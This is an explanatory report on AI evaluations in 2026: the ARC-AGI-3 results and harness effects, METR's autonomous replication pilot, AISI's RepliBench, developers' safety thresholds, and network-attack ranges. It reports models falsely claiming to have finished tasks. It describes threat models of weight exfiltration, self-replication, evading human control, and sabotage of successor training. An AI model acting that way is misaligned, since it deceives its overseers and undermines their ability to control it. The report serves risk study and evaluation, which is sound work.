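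That defence is stronger for autonomy than for intelligence. An agent's wrong action on a live computer network can do damage, while extra thought mostly costs money. But a low action count can't show that a machine learns as people do if the machine uses far more computation to reach its conclusions. ARC Prize had expected action counts to keep separating people from AI even after AI could finish the games. In September, however, it found that GPT-6 Astra, with a harness that preserved its reasoning, beat the human baseline on 96% of levels.

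Players may also not have been trying to save actions. OpenAI notes that models aren't told how ARC Prize will score them, and ARC Prize paid people for finishing games, with no bonus for using fewer actions. RHAE therefore partly measures how sparing a player happens to be with actions. A model that repeats an experiment to confirm a rule scores lower, though such caution might be useful in real work.

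People may also have understood better than the models what the test required. ARC Prize tells models that they are playing a game, that their goal is to win, and how to reply, but not that they have to discover the rules. A person given a game without instructions in a testing centre would almost certainly realise that they had to work out the rules. ARC Prize denies that people had an advantage, saying that both groups received the same prompt and list of actions and that neither knew the test was ARC-AGI. Chollet has responded to complaints about the sparse prompt by arguing that a general intelligence shouldn't need special guidance for games that ordinary people can play without any.

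People and models got the same instructions, but people could also learn from earlier games. The "first-time players" were new to each game, but they played about nine in a session, so by the second or third they knew that the rules were hidden, that the first level was easy and that later levels built on it. A model normally starts each game with no memory of the others. People's earlier experience probably saved them some actions, especially on early levels, but those levels carry the least weight, and the experience is unlikely to explain much of the gap between people and the models of March 2026.

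## How ARC-AGI-3 scores rose from under 1% to near 100% in 2026

The best official score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from half a percent to almost 100% in less than six months. The table lists the main results ARC Prize has published, all on the 55 semi-private games.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Standard |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | Standard |
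| About 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | Standard |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | Standard |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Standard |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% | Not stated |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% | Not stated |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% | Not stated |
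| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% | Not stated |

The *Standard harness* is minimal, is the same for every company's models, and keeps only a model's own notes. The *Provider Adapter harness* also preserves reasoning and condenses long histories, using the developer's features. ARC Prize doesn't name the harness beside each entry on its results page, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that a result may come from either. The page lists GPT-6 at 99.95%, which can only be the Provider Adapter result. The October and November scores could have come from either, so it isn't clear whether to compare them with Astra's 62.7% or its 99.9%.

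The early scores aren't perfectly comparable either. When ARC Prize tested Opus 4.8, it changed its instructions to explicitly invite models to carry context forward. It didn't retest six earlier models because doing so would have cost an estimated $40,000, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. But Opus 4.8 seems to have had the new instructions and still scored only 1.5%, so the wording can't explain much of the later rise.

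### How the early models failed

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviews 160 replays of the two models playing the public games. The foundation's staff wrote a winning strategy for each game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand.

Most often, a model noticed what an action did but didn't work out its purpose in the game. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a bucket and then dip it to reproduce a pattern. By its sixth step, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 had seen that one key turned the bucket and another applied the paint. It never worked out that it needed to combine the two actions, and it scored zero.

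Models also mistook the games for ones they already knew, such as Tetris, Frogger and Sokoban. GPT-5.5 thought ls20, the symbol-matching game, was Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball at a wall of bricks. Knowing other games could have helped, but the model assumed from a similar appearance that ls20 had the same rules, and it spent its actions testing that assumption.

Models sometimes won a level with a wrong theory of how the game worked. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions on the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing shapes into matching places, but the model kept clicking on the targets to "fill" them and never recovered.

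ARC Prize found that the two models tended to go wrong in opposite ways. Opus 4.7 settled quickly on a theory and acted on it even when it was wrong. GPT-5.5 came up with more ideas, including right ones, but didn't commit to any. In ar25, a game about mirrored movement, GPT-5.5 identified the mirroring, then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. The evidence about GPT-5.5 is somewhat indirect, because it didn't return its reasoning during the scored test and ARC Prize had to run it separately in a mode that drew out descriptions of its thinking.

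ARC Prize took all this as evidence about the models, but OpenAI soon argued that the harness had made its models lose their reasoning after every move. That loss would also make a model keep reconsidering what sort of game it was playing.

### OpenAI's July experiment

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games and 13.3% on the easier public ones. OpenAI found this puzzling in a model that had finished Pokémon FireRed, so its staff looked at how the official harness handled Sol's memory. They found two problems:

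- **The harness discarded Sol's reasoning.** Sol reasons privately before each action. Afterwards it could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and insights behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh on every turn.
- **The harness cut off old history.** Once the record of play exceeded 175,000 characters, the oldest messages disappeared. One picture of the game has 4,096 cells, so about forty pictures would fill the space even at one character per cell.

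OpenAI then ran Sol on the public games with two settings that it uses in its own products. One kept the model's private reasoning from turn to turn. The other, *compaction*, summarised the history when it grew too long, instead of deleting the start. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. It also finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

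Sol's parameters were the same in both runs, so it could retain what it learned during a game only through what the harness carried over, and the official harness carried over little of what Sol had concluded. When its reasoning was retained, Sol thought for less time before each action and followed more coherent strategies. In longer games, compaction preserved what Sol had learned. It also left more free space in the context window, and Sol can perform slightly worse when that window is nearly full.

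The 38.3% result reflects both settings, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. Part of the gain may also come from removing a mismatch between training and testing. OpenAI trains its models with access to their earlier reasoning, so the official harness made Sol play under conditions it hadn't been trained for.

Chollet largely accepted the point. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses that were built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He allows general settings that are available to every customer and were not developed for ARC-AGI-3. Different companies' models may therefore run under different conditions, which he considers acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

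That seems the right boundary, but the headline claim that Sol beat Opus 5 doesn't follow, because Sol's 38.3% came from the public games and Opus 5's 30.16% from the harder semi-private ones. Under the official harness, Sol's semi-private score was about three-fifths of its public score. If the same ratio held with the new settings, Sol would have scored about 22% on the semi-private games.

### GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses

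In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra both ways on the semi-private games. It also varied the *reasoning effort*, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it replies.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost (rounded) | Provider Adapter cost (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
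| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

Astra scored far higher with its effort set to none and the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort and only its own notes. If the "none" setting really produces no private reasoning, the adapter had no reasoning to preserve in that run, and the rise from 35.2% to 96.7% must have come from keeping the conversation itself. The conversation history would then matter more, and the retained reasoning less, than OpenAI's account of Sol suggests.

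Oddly, Astra's Standard score was twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort. ARC Prize doesn't explain this. Perhaps at low effort the model does some of its reasoning in private, which the harness discards, while with no effort it has to reason in its visible reply, where the reasoning can be kept. The Provider Adapter results show no such dip, which is consistent with this guess.

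Better memory also made the runs cheaper. ARC Prize compared the 167 cases in which Astra solved the same game at the same effort under both harnesses, and found that Astra used 49% less text with the Provider Adapter. Still, the 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize had paid its human players roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

A comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% spread after the launch. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, from the technology news site TNW, admits that the site had published it too. The two scores come from different harnesses. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, still a very large jump. TNW also reports that OpenAI's draft announcement gave Astra 98.6% and the published one 99.99%. The draft figure matches ARC Prize's run at maximum effort, but the published figure is slightly higher than any ARC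 Prize has listed for the model.

ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result because it thinks they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models under the same minimal conditions, and the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the features built for it. The Provider Adapter results matter more for judging risk, because any developer can switch those features on and a deployed agent will probably have them. The human players could also remember their earlier reasoning.

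### Astra's notes and its efficiency

Astra recorded each game's objects, rules and planned moves in a shorthand it invented as it played, whereas GPT-5.5's notes wandered from guess to guess. One of Astra's plans in the game s5i5 reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are the colours of two mechanisms and the order of the moves matters. In a note from the game wa30, Astra recorded the turn number, the player's coordinates, what the player was carrying and which way the player faced.

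Earlier models had shown early signs of this. ARC Prize noticed that Opus 4.8 treated the games as objects and systems, while Opus 4.7 had treated them as pictures. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 wrote equations for reflections, which the testers had not seen a model do before. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) records that the model also completed five public games that no earlier model had beaten.

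At maximum effort on the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Because of its caps, RHAE barely reflects a lead this large and can no longer distinguish Astra from a model that does even better.

ARC Prize found that a leading model tends either to misunderstand a game or to understand it and play about as efficiently as a person. This all-or-nothing pattern helps explain why scores rose so steeply. The scoring exaggerates the pattern because it squares an agent's efficiency relative to people, which leaves little credit for finishing games much less efficiently than they do.

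### Custom harnesses

Some teams got high scores much earlier by building a harness, the software around a model, specifically for these games. Before the launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build general harnesses using three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33. It then tested the harnesses on the whole public set, which the researchers had not seen. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of the game tr87, but the model scored 0% on bp35 with or without the harness.

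ARC Prize concludes that success with such harnesses on games their designers have seen doesn't carry over to unseen games, and The Decoder called the first game, tr87, "known" and the second "unfamiliar". But tr87 was not among the three games that the researchers worked from. By ARC Prize's own account, then, the harness worked on one new game and failed on another, which only 2 of 14 people finished. This uneven transfer is much better evidence for ARC Prize's other conclusion, that Opus 4.6 could read the grids and reply in the right format but lacked a good strategy.

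By late summer, agents with custom harnesses had reached the top score on the public set. Bedi (2026), in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, reported that an agent built on GPT-5.6 had completed all 183 levels with a score of 100. He released the software as a playground where agents learn from one another, but an agent that has learned from others' play is no longer new to the game. TNW reports that Opus 5 cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia, and contrasts this with the model's official score of 30.2%. The article doesn't say which games Nvidia used. If they were the public ones, as seems likely, the two results differ in both the games and the harness. The makers of Schema and VISTA also built harnesses for the games.

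Elaborate software doesn't always help. ARC Prize also runs a competition on Kaggle, a site for data-science contests, where entrants must use models small enough to run without outside servers. Tufa Labs, which won the first milestone prize, had its model write and run short programs as it played, much like the Duke harness, but the team found that hand-made tools made the model worse. The third-placed entrant built a system for generating and judging candidate moves, then got his best score with the extra components turned off. He also found that results on the public games were a poor guide to the competition ranking, as ARC Prize (2026) reported, which is a good reason to discount any claim of 100% on the public set.

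In another test, Astra used a harness called PRO-LONG that let it run code. In tu93, a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then added programs to handle combat and moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize treats this as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human players had no computer to program.

ARC Prize expects the best ideas from custom harnesses to become general features of commercial models, as happened with step-by-step reasoning, which began as a prompting technique. If that happens, scores on a benchmark that excludes harnesses will reflect work that a harness used to do.

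### Better adaptation, better memory or more practice

The harness experiments leave little doubt that memory contributed to the rise, because they changed how much a model could remember without changing the model. But memory can't explain all of the rise. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games. Five weeks later, Astra scored 99.9% on harder games with much the same features. On the Standard harness, the best score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in less than two months.

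It is harder to tell whether the newer models had become better at adapting in general or had practised on similar games. The two can overlap, because practice can improve adaptation within a limited range. DeepMind's AdA, for instance, adapted quickly to hidden rules of a familiar kind but failed at a task outside the range of its training. A language model trained on thousands of imitation ARC-AGI-3 games might adapt very well to the benchmark's hidden games but no better than before to anything else.

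ARC Prize calls this *domain-specific overfitting* and tries to keep it off the official leaderboard. It can refuse a harness made for the benchmark, but it can't inspect a commercial model's training data. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that models had probably already trained on imitations of ARC Prize's earlier grid puzzles. Training on imitations is harder with the new benchmark because the private games have different mechanics, but it may still work, since every game still has the same grid, the same seven actions, an easy first level and a hidden but fixed goal.

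The best outside evidence concerns Claude Opus 5. The Decoder points out that Anthropic developed it after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public, unlike its earlier models. Guanghan Ning tested it on Witness, his private set of interactive puzzle games, where it scored 43.4, level with two models released earlier. Its gain over Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thought that training on data from this genre would produce such a pattern, but his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

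Greg Kamradt, president of the ARC Prize Foundation, replied that one bad result on an unusual game might be an isolated setback. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite scoring far lower overall. He added that a puzzle with familiar mechanics doesn't test novelty. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole, but by much less.

Kamradt is right that two games can't settle the matter. The size of the gains is weak evidence too, because RHAE's squaring can turn a moderate improvement into a large multiple of a low score. The puzzle that Opus 5 solved in advance is stronger evidence. A model that states the rules before it has acted can't have learned them by exploring, so they must have come from training or from how the game looked. This doesn't show that Opus 5 did the same in ARC-AGI-3, but ARC Prize records every run and could check the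 recordings for rules a model wrote down before it had any evidence for them.

Astra's shorthand and low action counts don't show which explanation is right. A model would need few experiments if it was very good at learning, or if it had seen enough similar games to know which few mechanics to expect. Chollet's formula would score these two cases very differently because it deducts for priors, whereas RHAE counts only what happens after the game starts.

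Smaller models scored far lower, which is modest evidence that the high scores reflect a real difference in ability. ARC Prize lists Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.82% in October, nine days after the larger Sonnet 5.5 scored 72.44%. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash reached 5.81% in October, and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 2.55% in November. Inkling 2 Small also scored 81.7% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, so skill with those evidently doesn't carry over to the games by itself. If training on imitations of the games were enough to master ARC-AGI-3, companies could presumably raise their small models' scores the same way. But they may not bother to, or small models may be unable to learn from such games.

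Several experiments would give clearer answers:

- ARC Prize could run Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.5 with its developer's memory features. This would show how much of the low scores in the spring came from forgetting.
- Designers with no connection to ARC Prize could build new games with a different interface and different kinds of rules, then test people and models on them. If the models' scores fell sharply and people's didn't, practice on the ARC-AGI-3 format would be the likely reason.
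- A developer could train two copies of a model, one with imitation games and one without, and publish both scores.

Only a developer can do the last of these, and disclosure would be almost as useful. Anthropic had not explained Opus 5's gain when The Decoder wrote about it. OpenAI's July article describes how its models learn to use retained reasoning, but not whether they practise on games of this kind, and ARC Prize's analysis of Astra doesn't discuss the model's training data. Training on similar games plausibly explains part of the gains, but nobody outside the companies has been able to confirm or rule this out.

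### What ARC Prize concluded and what it plans next

ARC-AGI-3 tested whether AI could work out how a new environment behaves and reach its goal efficiently without instructions, and ARC Prize says that "Astra clears this bar". The foundation calls the result meaningful progress towards generalization but does not claim that Astra is AGI. Mike Knoop, who co-founded the foundation with Chollet, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The foundation had already warned at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

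Its main caveat is that the games are narrow, with deterministic rules and closed-ended goals. In a *deterministic* game, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, so one careful experiment can establish a rule. 17 of AutumnBench's 43 worlds aren't deterministic, and neither is a website that fails one time in ten. *Closed-ended* means every level has a fixed goal and a solution, so an agent is always right to keep looking for a solution.

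ARC Prize said in September that the subjects it was considering for its next benchmarks included recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, and open-ended innovation. Either would be much harder to score than a grid game. Testers could not set a human baseline for improving an AI system by recruiting ten members of the public for an afternoon, and an open-ended task has no winning state at which to stop counting actions.

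## Tests of autonomous replication and adaptation

Every level in ARC-AGI-3 has a solution, but problems on real computer networks may not, so an agent working there alone sometimes has to give up on one approach and find another. In 2023, evaluators included this ability in their definition of dangerous autonomy. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) reports that in July of that year the non-profit METR proposed testing whether AI agents could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new challenges. METR was then called ARC Evals, after the Alignment Research Center, which has no connection to Chollet's ARC puzzles.

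Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, call this combination *autonomous replication and adaptation* (ARA). An AI system is capable of ARA to the extent that it can do all of these things by itself:

- make money, for example through freelance work or crime
- use money or other resources to get more computing power
- install itself on new machines and improve itself
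- recognise that a strategy has failed and switch to another

Only the last item is about adaptation, and it is less demanding than Chollet's measure because efficiency isn't part of it. An agent meets the requirement equally well whether it changes course after two failures or a hundred.

The list does not include an agent's ability to steal its own weights from its developer, which might seem essential. METR left it out because an agent would not need it if someone else leaked or stole the weights, and METR wanted a threshold that would still be useful in that case.

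METR singled out ARA because it would make every other risk harder to limit. An evaluation usually tests a model for a short time, but a self-sustaining population of models could run for years and have thousands or millions of copies. It could spend its money on better software or on training a more capable successor. Evidence that the original model couldn't do something dangerous might then no longer apply.

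### METR's 2023 pilot

METR built four agents from Anthropic's Claude 1.3 and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, one early and one released. A harness let each agent run commands on a computer. Three of the agents could also browse the web and hand subtasks to fresh copies of themselves.

The 12 tasks ranged from finding a password in a computer's files to carrying out a phishing attack. For the phishing task, staff planned to intercept any emails and play the victim. METR chose tasks that it thought were easier than ARA, so an agent capable of ARA should have completed most or all of them. Each agent tried each task once.

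All four agents found the password. Two made a phone call through an online service, two looked up a figure on Wikipedia, and one listed the BBC's most-read articles. No agent completed any of the other eight tasks, which included counting the dogs in a picture and setting up a language model on a rented server. The agents completed 9 of 48 runs, and the best agent completed 4 of its 12. Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were far from capable of ARA.

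The pilot tested what the models could do, not what they would have done if left alone. When a model refused to do something, staff usually replaced the refusal with a statement that it would make a plan, and the model then continued. They did this ten times in one phishing run.

The agents could often write a sensible plan and carry out many of its steps, but they consistently failed to overcome difficulties along the way. They recovered from some mistakes, especially when an error message explained the problem. Without such help, they often misjudged what had gone wrong, for example by blaming their login details for a mistake in their code. One agent, asked to find the number of votes in Austria's 2022 presidential election, didn't scroll far enough down the page and decided to wait until the results were out. Another agent ended more than half of its failed tasks repeating itself instead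 of trying something new.

The harness may have caused some of these apparent failures of adaptation. It deleted the oldest actions once the record grew too long, much as ARC Prize's official harness later did with GPT-5.6 Sol. An agent that can no longer see what it has tried is likely to try it again. METR also set the models to always pick their most likely output, and noted that small changes to this setting might affect the loops.

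Kinniment and colleagues did not extend their conclusion to later agents, because better harnesses, further training or larger models could each make an agent more capable. They warned that their tests gave no good assurance about a model trained with 100 times as much effective computing power, unless someone tested it again during training. As an example of the effect of further training, they reported that the released version of GPT-4 completed a few more tasks than the early one, although OpenAI had trained it further to be helpful and harmless, not to replicate. This is weak evidence for the effect of training, because the early version also had a shorter memory.

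### RepliBench

The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, a set of tests from 2025, covers replication in much more detail. The institute, which is part of the British government, adapted an engineering method called fault tree analysis. Engineers use it to start from a possible accident and work backwards to everything that would have to happen first. Working backwards from an AI system that spreads across the internet, the institute arrived at four families of capability:

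| Family | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | Get a copy of its own weights out of a controlled system |
| Obtaining resources | Acquire money or computing power |
| Replicating onto compute | Set up working copies of itself on new machines |
| Persistence | Keep its access to those machines and avoid coming back under human control |

None of the four families is specifically for adaptation. Together they contain 20 evaluations, made up of 65 tasks according to the text of the institute's post and 86 according to a caption.

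The institute tested seven leading models. The best one scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 evaluations, and on 9 of the 20 when only the hardest versions counted. These scores are less impressive than they sound, because they give the model ten attempts and count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds only 7% of the time passes the 50% mark:

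$$1 - (1 - 0.07)^{10} \approx 0.52$$

Allowing ten attempts is reasonable for a task that an agent could safely repeat, such as renting a server, but too generous for one where a single failure would alert the people trying to stop the agent.

Models did best with well-defined interfaces, such as the websites of companies that rent out computing power. They had trouble setting up copies that kept running, and they could not get past the more realistic protections around model weights. Every model failed a simulated identity check like those banks use. The institute expected this barrier to weaken soon, because image generators had improved since it ran the tests.

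Some failures may have had causes other than a lack of ability. Models sometimes claimed to have finished a task without doing anything, skipped steps that seemed unethical, or refused to continue after noticing that they were in a simulation. These runs could make a model look less capable than it is. They also fit poorly with the institute's suggestion that a lack of ability, more than a lack of motivation, may keep models from replicating outside the laboratory.

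### From under 5% to over 60%

The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the end of 2025, gives results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

The institute nevertheless thought that models were unlikely to replicate under real-world conditions. Its tasks were simplified and run in controlled environments, whereas a real attempt would require several actions in sequence without anyone noticing. The models were also better at the early stages, such as getting money and computing power, than at setting up copies and keeping them running. The institute had found no evidence of a model trying to replicate without being told to.

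The rise is too large to dismiss, but much of it may have come from the models' familiarity with the tasks. Renting a server and installing software are ordinary commercial work, so developers have good reason to train models to do them. The two models that scored above 60% came out before Claude Opus 4.6, which scored close to zero on the games in ARC-AGI-3, so they probably would not have done much better on those games. If they would not have, a model could pass most of these replication tests while being very poor at learning an unfamiliar game.

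### From the parts to the whole

*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* points out that METR tested key steps of the process instead of the whole. RepliBench also tests individual steps. This is safer and makes it easier to see where a model fails, but evaluators still have to infer from the results whether the model could complete the whole process.

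Suppose replication has $n$ stages, and the agent's chance of completing stage $i$ is $p_i$ once it has completed the stages before it. Its chance of completing them all is:

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n$$

A hypothetical agent with a 60% chance at each of four stages succeeds overall only 13% of the time. If it can try each stage up to three times, and a new attempt is as likely to work as the first, its chance at each stage rises to about 94%:

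$$P = \big(1 - 0.4^3\big)^4 \approx 0.77$$

Both calculations assume the same skill at each stage, but they differ in whether the agent notices a failure and then tries something that could work. An agent stuck in a loop, like those in METR's pilot, would stay near 13%, and so would one whose first failure led to its detection. Adaptation, the last item in METR's definition, therefore matters a great deal, and separate scores for money, computing power and copying can miss it.

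Component tests measure adaptation when a task contains a surprise. METR's agents used some real websites, and an unplanned security check stopped one agent from signing up. RepliBench uses simulated services where possible, which protects outsiders and makes runs easier to repeat but probably removes many such surprises. One of its persistence tasks gives the agent a fixed specification to follow.

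A tester could deliberately reintroduce the surprises. AutumnBench changes a rule partway through a game, and a replication test could similarly withdraw a service mid-run and record whether the agent found another way to finish. The institute lists complete tests in realistic security environments as future work. Its *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks for practising attacks, already link many steps together.

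Passing every component task doesn't show that a model can replicate. The model might fail to connect the steps, get caught, or meet an obstacle that none of the tasks included. The institute explicitly declines to infer that ability from the component results.

If models can't perform all the tasks, the paper concludes that they "likely can't autonomously replicate", provided that its account of what replication requires is right. A developer could use this in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, by showing that the model lacks a necessary ability. This reasoning is sounder than inferring from a list of passes that a model can replicate, because lacking one ability is enough to prevent replication if that ability is really necessary.

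But it is hard to be sure that an ability is necessary. A model that can't pass an identity check might pay a person to do it. A model wouldn't need to get past the protections around its weights if someone had already leaked them, which is why METR left that ability out of its definition. A model's failure on a test is also reassuring only if the model was trying and had a good harness, and only until the next model comes out.

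Adaptation further weakens the inference from a failed component to safety. The better an agent is at finding another route when one is blocked, the less likely testers are to have listed every route it could take. A failed component is good evidence of safety for an agent like those of 2023, which rarely found a second route, but it would be weaker evidence for an agent that could find one.

### Replication in developers' safety frameworks

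OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, doesn't yet list ARA among its main risks. Version 2, from April 2025, separates *Tracked Categories*, such as cybersecurity, from *Research Categories*, which could lead to severe harm but don't yet meet OpenAI's criteria for tracking. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* puts both ARA and "Long-range Autonomy" in the research group, for which OpenAI was still developing threat models and tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to this version on 1 September 2026, although eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) had reported in August that a new one was coming.

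A forum post, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, argues that OpenAI should track autonomous replication at the top level. According to the post, OpenAI does not consider replication worrying enough unless someone can name a particular harm that comes with it. The post argues that it is hopeless to defend only against moves one can describe in detail. OpenAI's caution has some merit, since a threshold is of little use without a threat model and a test that can show when a model has crossed it. But the objection is stronger here than for most risks, because METR's worry about ARA was that nobody could say what a large population of copies might do.

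The framework does consider autonomy under cybersecurity. OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra to be its first model at the "Critical" level. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The threshold concerns what the model can break into, however it learned to do so, although finding an unknown flaw may well take some adaptation. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet regulators' requirements, includes a risk tier for loss of control.

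Anthropic has moved away from ARA. According to the 2025 paper on self-replication, the company once interpreted ARA as progress towards gathering resources, exploiting security flaws, deceiving people and surviving without human intervention. That interpretation already left out the ability to change a failed strategy. By October 2024, Anthropic's autonomy evaluation used tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, according to its history of the policy. In March 2025, the company split its threshold for AI research into two levels, one for fully automating entry-level research and one for dramatically speeding up progress.

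Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, includes two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and two that concern autonomy:

- **Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings.** People rely heavily on the AI systems, which have extensive access to sensitive assets and at least a moderate capacity to pursue goals independently and covertly. It is plausible that they could commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.
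- **Automated research and development.** AI could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or has plausibly helped to double the rate of AI progress.

None of these four thresholds tests replication or adaptation to new environments. The sabotage threshold depends partly on access, so a model could meet it without any change in ability if a company began to rely on it more. Anthropic expects this threshold to apply first to systems used inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors. Such a model could do serious harm without copying itself to the outside world, and it might know its surroundings very well. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) accordingly lists misalignment in high-stakes settings as its first threat from autonomy.

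Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating entry-level research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and more subjective.

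## Comparing ARC-AGI-3 scores with time horizons and cyber tests

A test has *predictive validity* if its scores predict an outcome outside the test, as school aptitude scores are supposed to predict grades. Chollet had no evidence of predictive validity for his 2019 puzzles, and ARC Prize's case for the ARC-AGI-3 games rests largely on their resemblance to real work. Evaluators would like to know whether a model that scores high on the games will also work well alone on a long job, and whether one that scores low will get stuck.

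The ideal study would score many models on the games and then follow them through months of unsupervised work, but none seems to exist. The next best option is to compare ARC-AGI-3 with tests that look more like work. METR measures the length of tasks that models can complete, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated attacks on company networks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines dozens of benchmarks into one index of general capability.

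### Scoring the other tests

For most of its tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts success from the human time, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The curve has roughly this form:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

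Here $t$ is the time a person needs, $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the *50% time horizon*, the value of $t$ at which the model has an even chance of success. A 12-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model can run by itself. Models usually finish much faster than people do. Success rates can also vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third and sometimes solved the rest.

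METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. METR compares the human testers to new hires, who know the field but not the project.

The Epoch Capabilities Index borrows a method from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model $m$ on a benchmark $b$:

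$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

$C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope. Epoch AI estimates all three together from a table of scores on 41 benchmarks, and sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. The slope measures how sharply a benchmark separates models. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 13 more points of capability on the ARC-AGI grid puzzles, but about 35 on a machine-learning benchmark called WeirdML.

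AISI tests network attacks in its cyber ranges. One range, *The Last Ones*, involves a 32-step attack on a small company network with no active defences. AISI counts how many steps a model completes and how many runs reach the end. *Zero Energy*, a newer range, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The model's one objective is to take administrative control of the company's research systems, and it has to find its own route.

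### The results side by side

The table lists models with an ARC-AGI-3 score and at least one time-horizon or cyber test result. All dates are in 2026, and a dash marks a missing result.

| Model | ARC-AGI-3, semi-private games | METR 50% time horizon | AISI network attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% (March, Standard harness) | About 12 hours (February, corrected in March) | – |
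| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% (spring, Standard harness) | – | The Last Ones: 3 of 10 runs (spring, up to 100 million tokens) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% (July, Standard harness) | 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours, depending on the scoring (June) | Zero Energy: no successful run (December, safeguards off) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% (September, Standard harness); 99.9% (September, Provider Adapter harness) | About a work week (November, larger set of tasks) | Zero Energy: 11 of 11 completed runs (December, safeguards off) |
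| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100.00% (November, harness not stated) | – | Zero Energy: 12 of 12 runs (December, safeguards off) |

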